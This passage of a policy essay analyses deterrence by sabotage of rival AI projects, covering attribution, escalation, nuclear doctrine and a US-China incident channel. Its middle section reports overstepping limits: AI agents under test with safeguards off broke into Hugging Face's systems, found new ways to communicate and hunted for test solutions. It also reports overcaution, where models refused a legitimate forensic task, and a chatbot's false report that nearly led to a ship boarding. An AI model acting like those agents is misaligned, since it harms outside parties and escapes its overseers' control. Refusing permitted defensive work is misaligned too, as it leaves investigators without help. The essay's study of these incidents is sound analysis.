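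Hendrycks and Khoja's reply works less well for the rest of their proposal. They want threats of sabotage to lead to talks and inspections, but a leader cannot negotiate with an unknown attacker, or know whether a concession to China would end attacks that might be Russian. The higher rungs of the escalation ladder also require a state to identify itself, because it can hardly threaten a rival's ports or armed forces over the rival's AI project without revealing who is making the demand.

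Attribution also determines whether the victim can retaliate lawfully. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for a wrongful act, so it has to identify that state first. International law does not settle whether lesser responses require attribution, according to the same paper. In the United States, naming a country strengthens the president's legal authority to respond, because Congress has authorised action against attacks from particular countries.

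The more harm a mistaken attribution would do, the more confident a government needs to be before it punishes anyone. If punishing the wrong nuclear power would do nine times as much harm as punishing the right one would do good, the government should be at least 90% sure before it acts, so moderate confidence would probably not be enough.

### Secrecy and warning

Hendrycks and colleagues value the "cover" that unpredictable training runs give cyberattacks, but also want each side's readiness to attack to be "common knowledge". How much these aims conflict depends on how soon a victim would suspect sabotage.

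Suppose that ordinary faults ruin 20% of a laboratory's long training runs, that a saboteur would ruin 90%, and that the laboratory initially thinks it 10% likely that it has a saboteur. After one failed run, that chance rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The laboratory should still think an innocent fault more likely. If the next run fails too, the chance of sabotage rises to about 69%, assuming that ordinary faults affect each run independently. A rival that ruins only one run may therefore escape suspicion but deter nobody. China would have to ruin two or three runs to catch up, and its sabotage would become harder to hide with each one.

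A state could announce a general policy of sabotage while denying particular attacks. Its rivals would know what it was prepared to do, and it could still avoid a public confrontation over each incident. But it would become the first suspect whenever a rival's project failed, even when it had done nothing.

The attacker could also admit an attack privately to the victim's leaders, which would warn them without creating public pressure to hit back. But any state could claim credit for a fault it had not caused to look stronger. To prove its claim, the attacker might have to reveal details that would help the victim prevent the next attack.

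### Blaming the wrong party

On the figures above, two training runs in a row would fail by accident 4% of the time, so on average one in 25 laboratories that nobody is attacking would still have good reason to suspect sabotage. A government that already expected an attack might suspect it after only one failure. Barnett and Scher suggest that an American national AI project should continually study the attacks against it. Records of those attacks would also help the project recognise ordinary faults.

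Even if the sabotage is real, it may be the work of a third state. Russia has reason to sabotage American AI and let China take the blame. Motive usually helps investigators rule out suspects, but under MAIM every state that fears the leader has much the same motive. Washington would have to rely more on technical traces, which attackers can fake. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* warns analysts to expect attackers to plant false clues and imitate other groups, and to give more weight to habits that persist from one attack to the next.

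Russian hackers left false clues in February 2018, when they disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of their software resembled North Korean code, and some early analyses pointed to North Korea or China. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that one of the clues was a forgery. American officials privately blamed Russian military intelligence within weeks, according to the Washington Post, but prosecutors did not charge six of its officers until October 2020. Russia denied involvement. A government that had to respond within days might have blamed the wrong country.

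A government can also obscure its role by delegating sabotage to non-state agents, as *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes. Investigators who trace an attack to a criminal gang still have to find out whether a government ordered it. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required proof that a state had effective control of the operation in which an armed group broke the law. Paying or sheltering a gang would not necessarily meet that test.

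A government could also mistake an ordinary crime for sabotage by a rival. A ransomware gang might lock a laboratory's computers and ruin a training run without knowing what it was, and the victim's government might suspect a rival because of the timing.

### An attack with no state behind it

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. At first nobody knew who was responsible. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructs what happened inside OpenAI from a talk the company gave in August.

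- 4 July: OpenAI's agents caused an outage in the company's own systems. Staff closed the weakness behind it, but the agents had found another way to communicate by 8 July.
- 11 to 13 July: The agents attacked Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, Hugging Face later dated the start of the hacking to 9 July.
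- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI got in touch to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI.
- 19 July: OpenAI identified an intrusion into its own systems and linked it to its testing.
- 20 July: OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that had turned up in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attacker.

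OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were behind the breach of Hugging Face's systems. It said it had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off, and that the models had gone looking for the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

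Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion in hours instead of days. The company worked out what the attacker had done and recognised that an autonomous system was responsible, but it could not tell which model the system used or who was running it. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but the answer came about ten days after the attack began, and only because OpenAI asked for help with what it took to be a separate problem, which a state that had sabotaged a rival would not do.

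If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Chinese investigators who traced the attack to OpenAI would have identified the right machines but found no human operator. They might well have concluded that Washington had ordered the attack. American officials would have truthfully denied it, and until 20 July OpenAI could have sincerely denied it too. China could not easily have distinguished those denials from lies.

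The incident also gives real saboteurs a new excuse. A government could attack a rival through an AI company and blame a test that had gone wrong. To check the story, the victim would need the company's internal records, which a foreign government might refuse to hand over.

Those records can take time to interpret even when everybody cooperates. The Record noted that the two companies' first accounts differed materially on how the attack unfolded. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, alongside a 91-page independent analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In July OpenAI had blamed a combination of models, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the attack mainly to a single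 model that the company used only for internal research.

Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which would have complicated any suspicion that China was responsible. The company ran it on its own computers after the American models it first tried refused the task because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that this is a reason not to ban Chinese models, but accepts that they could contain deliberate flaws. In a dispute with China, investigators who relied on such a model would have to show that it had not missed evidence of Chinese involvement.

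One incident is not enough to estimate how often AI agents will attack outsiders by accident, and these agents were working with reduced safeguards. But a government that finds that an AI system has broken into a laboratory's network now has to consider that nobody ordered the attack, and that the company responsible may not yet know about it. The American and Chinese governments could use their planned channel for talks on AI to ask each other about such incidents, though the government asked might need a week or so to find out what happened.

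## How sabotage could grow into a wider war

A government that has worked out who sabotaged its AI project still has to decide how to respond. If it retaliates, the attacker faces the same decision. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, thinks that leaders usually go to war deliberately rather than by accident. For rivalry over AI to cause a war, someone would have to want to use force and accept the probable consequences. Governments often want to use force but decide against it, and wars between states have been rare for the past 80 years. But Mueller warns that something smaller than a war can grow into a small war, and that a small war can become a big one.

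### Retaliation in kind

If China sabotaged an American training run, the United States could sabotage a Chinese one in return. But the American AI industry is much larger, so the United States would probably lose more in the exchange. Suppose the leading American project is worth 100 to the United States and the leading Chinese project is worth 20 to China. If each country destroyed the other's project, the United States would lose 80 more than China. To inflict an equal loss, it would have to attack targets outside AI, perhaps China's ports or banks. Chinese leaders would probably see an attack on their ports as a new act of aggression rather than as part of a proportionate response.

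Each side may also think its losses are larger than the other side intended. If both governments want only to match the damage they have suffered, but each overestimates it by half, the fourth retaliation would do about five times as much damage as the original attack ($1.5^4 \approx 5.1$).

### Damage beyond the AI project

An attack on a data centre can spread to things the attacker meant to leave alone. In 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive software called NotPetya in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, and the White House estimated the damage at about 10 billion dollars. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia, and the United States imposed sanctions, but nobody responded with force.

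Power grids are a more likely source of trouble between the United States and China, because each country already suspects the other of preparing to attack its grid. American officials say that Chinese state hackers, a group Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, have broken into the networks of power, water and transport companies to be able to disrupt those services in a crisis. China denies it. If a cyberattack on one American data centre blacked out the surrounding area, American officials might conclude that the wider attack they fear had begun.

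The attack might also disrupt the armed forces. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which also run large commercial data centres. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military uses of AI are so intertwined that outsiders can hardly tell them apart. The most secret military work runs in separate facilities, but a foreign government may not know exactly which military systems depend on which commercial data centres.

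James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has studied a similar problem, which he calls entanglement. Some satellites and communication networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state that attacked them to win a conventional battle could make its enemy think a nuclear attack was coming. Disabling a data centre could cause the same alarm if the victim's generals suddenly lost some of their information and did not know why.

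### Missiles on a nuclear power's territory

The risk of a wider war would increase sharply if a state used missiles. The United States could hit Chinese data centres with conventional cruise missiles from bombers or submarines. China has fewer ways to reach the American mainland. It built its intercontinental missiles to carry nuclear warheads, and American satellites and radar cannot detect whether an incoming missile is carrying one. A president might have less than half an hour to decide whether a missile heading for a data centre in Texas was the start of a nuclear war.

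China might avoid this by using drones launched from inside the United States. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. That raid, in June 2025, damaged nuclear-capable bombers, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A month earlier, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other's air bases with missiles and drones, then agreed to a ceasefire after four days of fighting.

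Nuclear powers can therefore suffer attacks on their own soil without using their nuclear weapons. But Ukraine, India and Pakistan were not trying to stop an enemy from gaining permanent dominance. A rival would bomb a data centre because it thought superintelligence was close, and one reason to fear superintelligence is that it might make nuclear forces useless. The attack would come when both governments were already worried about their ability to retaliate.

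Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely even then, because too much could go wrong. He is more concerned about an intense crisis or the early days of a war, when each side fears the other will strike first. Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

### Other countries and hidden projects

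Countries with no leading AI project could also start or join the fighting. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that Russia might prefer preventive war to being left behind. A settlement between the United States and China would not remove this motive, because two countries that developed superintelligence together could dominate Russia as easily as one could. Russia also has enough nuclear weapons that neither could safely ignore its objections.

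Alliances could widen a conflict as well. NATO members agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could count as an attack on all of them, though they would decide case by case. American companies also build data centres abroad, so an attack on an American project could hit a third country's territory.

A war that began over something else could also spread to AI. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. A government that had prepared to disable a rival's AI projects would already have the plans. The victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was meant to affect the fighting or to settle the AI race.

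A victim that expected more attacks might rebuild in secret, as Iraq did after the raid on Osirak. Secrecy could make the next attack larger, because a rival that knew only that the project was at one of five sites would have to disable all five to be sure of stopping it. Most of the damage would then fall on customers and workers who had nothing to do with the project. The developers might also skip safety tests to finish before anyone found the project, which would increase the risk that they lost control of what they built.

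### Why a threat of sabotage can itself be deterred

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threat MAIM depends on may not be believable, because the victim can threaten to retaliate. They suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration kept open the option of using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on civilian infrastructure and on the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and control the American response. The definition depends on an attack's target and effect, so it could cover a cyberattack as well as a missile strike.

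In its more restrained 2022 review, the Biden administration described deterring nuclear attack as the fundamental role of American nuclear weapons, but it also wanted them to deter a narrow range of other attacks with strategic effects. Neither administration said whether an attack on an AI data centre would count.

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the promise in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. Taken literally, the promise rules out a nuclear response to a cyberattack or a conventional missile strike. But the Pentagon judged in its 2024 report on China's armed forces that China would probably consider using nuclear weapons if a non-nuclear attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or had effects comparable to those of a nuclear strike.

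On paper, American doctrine therefore does more to deter sabotage than Chinese doctrine. This is a difficulty for MAIM, because China is behind in AI and would have to make most of the threats.

Even a small risk of nuclear war could outweigh the benefits of sabotage. Suppose that stopping an American project would be worth 100 to China, that an attack has a 50% chance of success, and that a nuclear war would cost China 5,000. The expected gain is 50, and a 1% chance of nuclear war is enough to cancel it:

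$$0.5 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 5000 = 0.$$

But the American threat of nuclear retaliation is much less believable against covert hacking. A nuclear response would invite a Chinese nuclear attack on American cities, so Chinese leaders could reasonably put the chance of an American nuclear response far below 1%. Mueller thinks there must be some level below which a limited or ambiguous attack has little or no chance of provoking a nuclear response. Nobody, including the government that would have to respond, can be certain in advance where that level is.

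A cautious saboteur would therefore stay well below that level, which would rule out the attacks most likely to stop a project for long. Washington might then put up with the hacking and keep racing.

A government could try to make its threat more believable by automating the response so that no leader could back down, but this would also remove the last chance to notice a mistake. Mueller mentions automation as the extreme case and compares it to the "doomsday machine" imagined by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn.

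### Why sabotage might stay below war

Rivals have hacked one another for decades without going to war over it. After Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran disrupted the websites of American banks, and others wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Iran's enemies did not respond to these attacks with force.

The United States did not go to war over any of the 44 state hacking campaigns on the Congressional Research Service's list either. However, 44 cases are too few to rule out a small chance. If each campaign had an independent chance $w$ of leading to war, the chance of seeing no wars at all would be

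$$(1-w)^{44},$$

which is still 5% when $w$ is about 6.6%. A risk of a few per cent for each campaign would therefore fit the record. Many of the campaigns were also spying or theft, which victims tolerate more readily than destruction.

Cyberattacks can replace violence. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Donald Trump called off air strikes at the last moment. American officials told reporters that he had approved a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead. The American public seems willing to accept such restraint. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack that did similar damage.

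Fearon suggests that hacking might also restrain governments, because a general who fears that an enemy has penetrated the army's computers cannot be confident that a complicated operation will work. If both sides have this doubt, both have more reason not to start a war. Fearon expects the effect to be mild, and it could disappear if one side became much better than the other at finding intruders.

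These cases are good evidence that a spoiled training run would not lead directly to war. They are much weaker evidence of how a country that believes it is months from superintelligence would respond to a long campaign of sabotage, because none of them involved a technology that the victim expected to determine its future.

MAIM's supporters also see an advantage in starting with mild attacks, because each step on their ladder shows that the attacker is serious and gives both governments time to bargain before the next one. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 offers some support for gradual pressure, though Wildeford and Delaney fear confrontations more dangerous than that one. John F. Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he ordered a naval blockade instead, and the two governments used the extra days to negotiate.

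The blockade also brought American warships into contact with Soviet submarines. The Americans did not know that the submarines were carrying nuclear torpedoes. A slower crisis leaves more time for talks, but more can also go wrong while it lasts.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a race without any agreed rules would be more dangerous than MAIM. Whether they are right depends partly on how many attacks MAIM would involve. Suppose an unmanaged race led to one panicked attack with a 20% chance of causing a major war. Under MAIM, suppose agreed steps cut the risk to 1% per attack, but states attacked more often because sabotage had become normal. MAIM would be safer if there were ten attacks, with a total risk of about 10%, but more dangerous if there were thirty, with a total risk of about 26%. Developers can recover from most attacks, so stopping them might well take many.

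### What exercises can show

Nobody has fought a war over AI, so researchers use role-playing exercises and mathematical models. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants acted as advisers to the American president, and somebody playing the national security adviser led the discussion.

At the start, American intelligence agencies reported that China had decided to spend 200 billion dollars to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed that it had already built AGI and asked the government for support. The participants had to decide whether to believe either claim, what each would mean for national security, and what the president should do.

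Their advice depended largely on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or countering China's progress. Those more worried about safety would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

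The split suggests that the same intelligence report could lead one administration to negotiate and another to consider sabotage. It also shows how time pressure could cause escalation, since the officials most alarmed about AGI would be most willing to skip the procedures that catch mistakes.

But the exercise cannot show how China would respond, because every player was advising the American side. It also cannot measure the chance of war. If a game ended peacefully in all six runs, the true chance of war in that scenario could still be as high as 39%, by the same calculation as for the hacking campaigns. Players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong. The war games that Abecassis cites have the same limits.

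A mathematical model avoids some of these problems because its assumptions are stated exactly. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a series of games. In these games, competition becomes fiercer and the situation less stable when there are AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", when the players meet repeatedly, and when they can strike pre-emptively.

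This result supports the critics who think preparing to strike first makes a race more dangerous. But the players in the model care only about the payoffs the author gives them. A real government might be more cautious or more frightened than they are, and the model gives no way to tell which.

Government planners have done little to prepare for such a crisis, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of about 80 officials and experts in September 2025. One speaker called advanced AI systems "deception machines" that could leave governments and armed forces unsure what was real. The federation's proposals include war games about how AI might drive escalation.

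### A false report about a Chinese ship

An American operation in the spring of 2026 showed how false information from an AI system could bring the United States and China closer to a clash. CNN reported it on 18 September, and *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) drew more attention to it in The Intercept ten days later. The episode involved a decision about whether to use force against a nuclear power because of an intelligence report. Sabotaging a rival's AI project would involve the same kind of decision, though this operation had nothing to do with such sabotage.

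According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials checked the report and found the error.

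The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not comment. One source said the report had "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and American warships followed it for weeks. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found nothing. China was furious, but the dispute went no further.

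A false report about a data centre would be harder to correct than one about a ship. Inspectors can open a ship's containers and may have weeks to do it. An official who read that a Chinese laboratory had begun an intelligence recursion could not send anyone to look, and might believe that waiting would be fatal. The report about the ship also followed a standard format, which made the chatbot's guess look like the work of an intelligence agency. This is a reason to tell leaders how analysts reached their conclusions.

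### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to set up a direct line for emergencies involving AI, which they announced in late September 2026 after Trump and Xi met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and the Chinese government as calling them "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the channel is not limited to systems far beyond human ability. The governments also agreed to hold a separate dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI.

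Neither statement defined an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without permission. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, and then agree on how serious an event must be for them to notify each other. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

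A channel like this would be useful after an accident such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would now assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. The channel could carry that assurance within minutes, but Washington could not have explained that attack until OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

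The channel would help less with deliberate sabotage. A spoiled training run would probably not meet Chan's standard of serious harm, and a government that asked about one would reveal that its project was in trouble. A covert saboteur would deny involvement. An open attacker could use the channel to say that it had hit one project and would go no further, which might keep the exchange limited if the victim believed it.

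By mid-November the United States and China were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the talks, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its controls on the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent.

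After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If both countries kept to the new understanding, neither could deter sabotage by automating a major military response.

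However, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. The governments have not said which operations count as major, so a cyberattack on a data centre might not qualify. A human was also involved at every stage of the American operation against the Chinese ship.

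An emergency line also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined to talk. A government that had just lost its most important AI project might be even less willing to answer.
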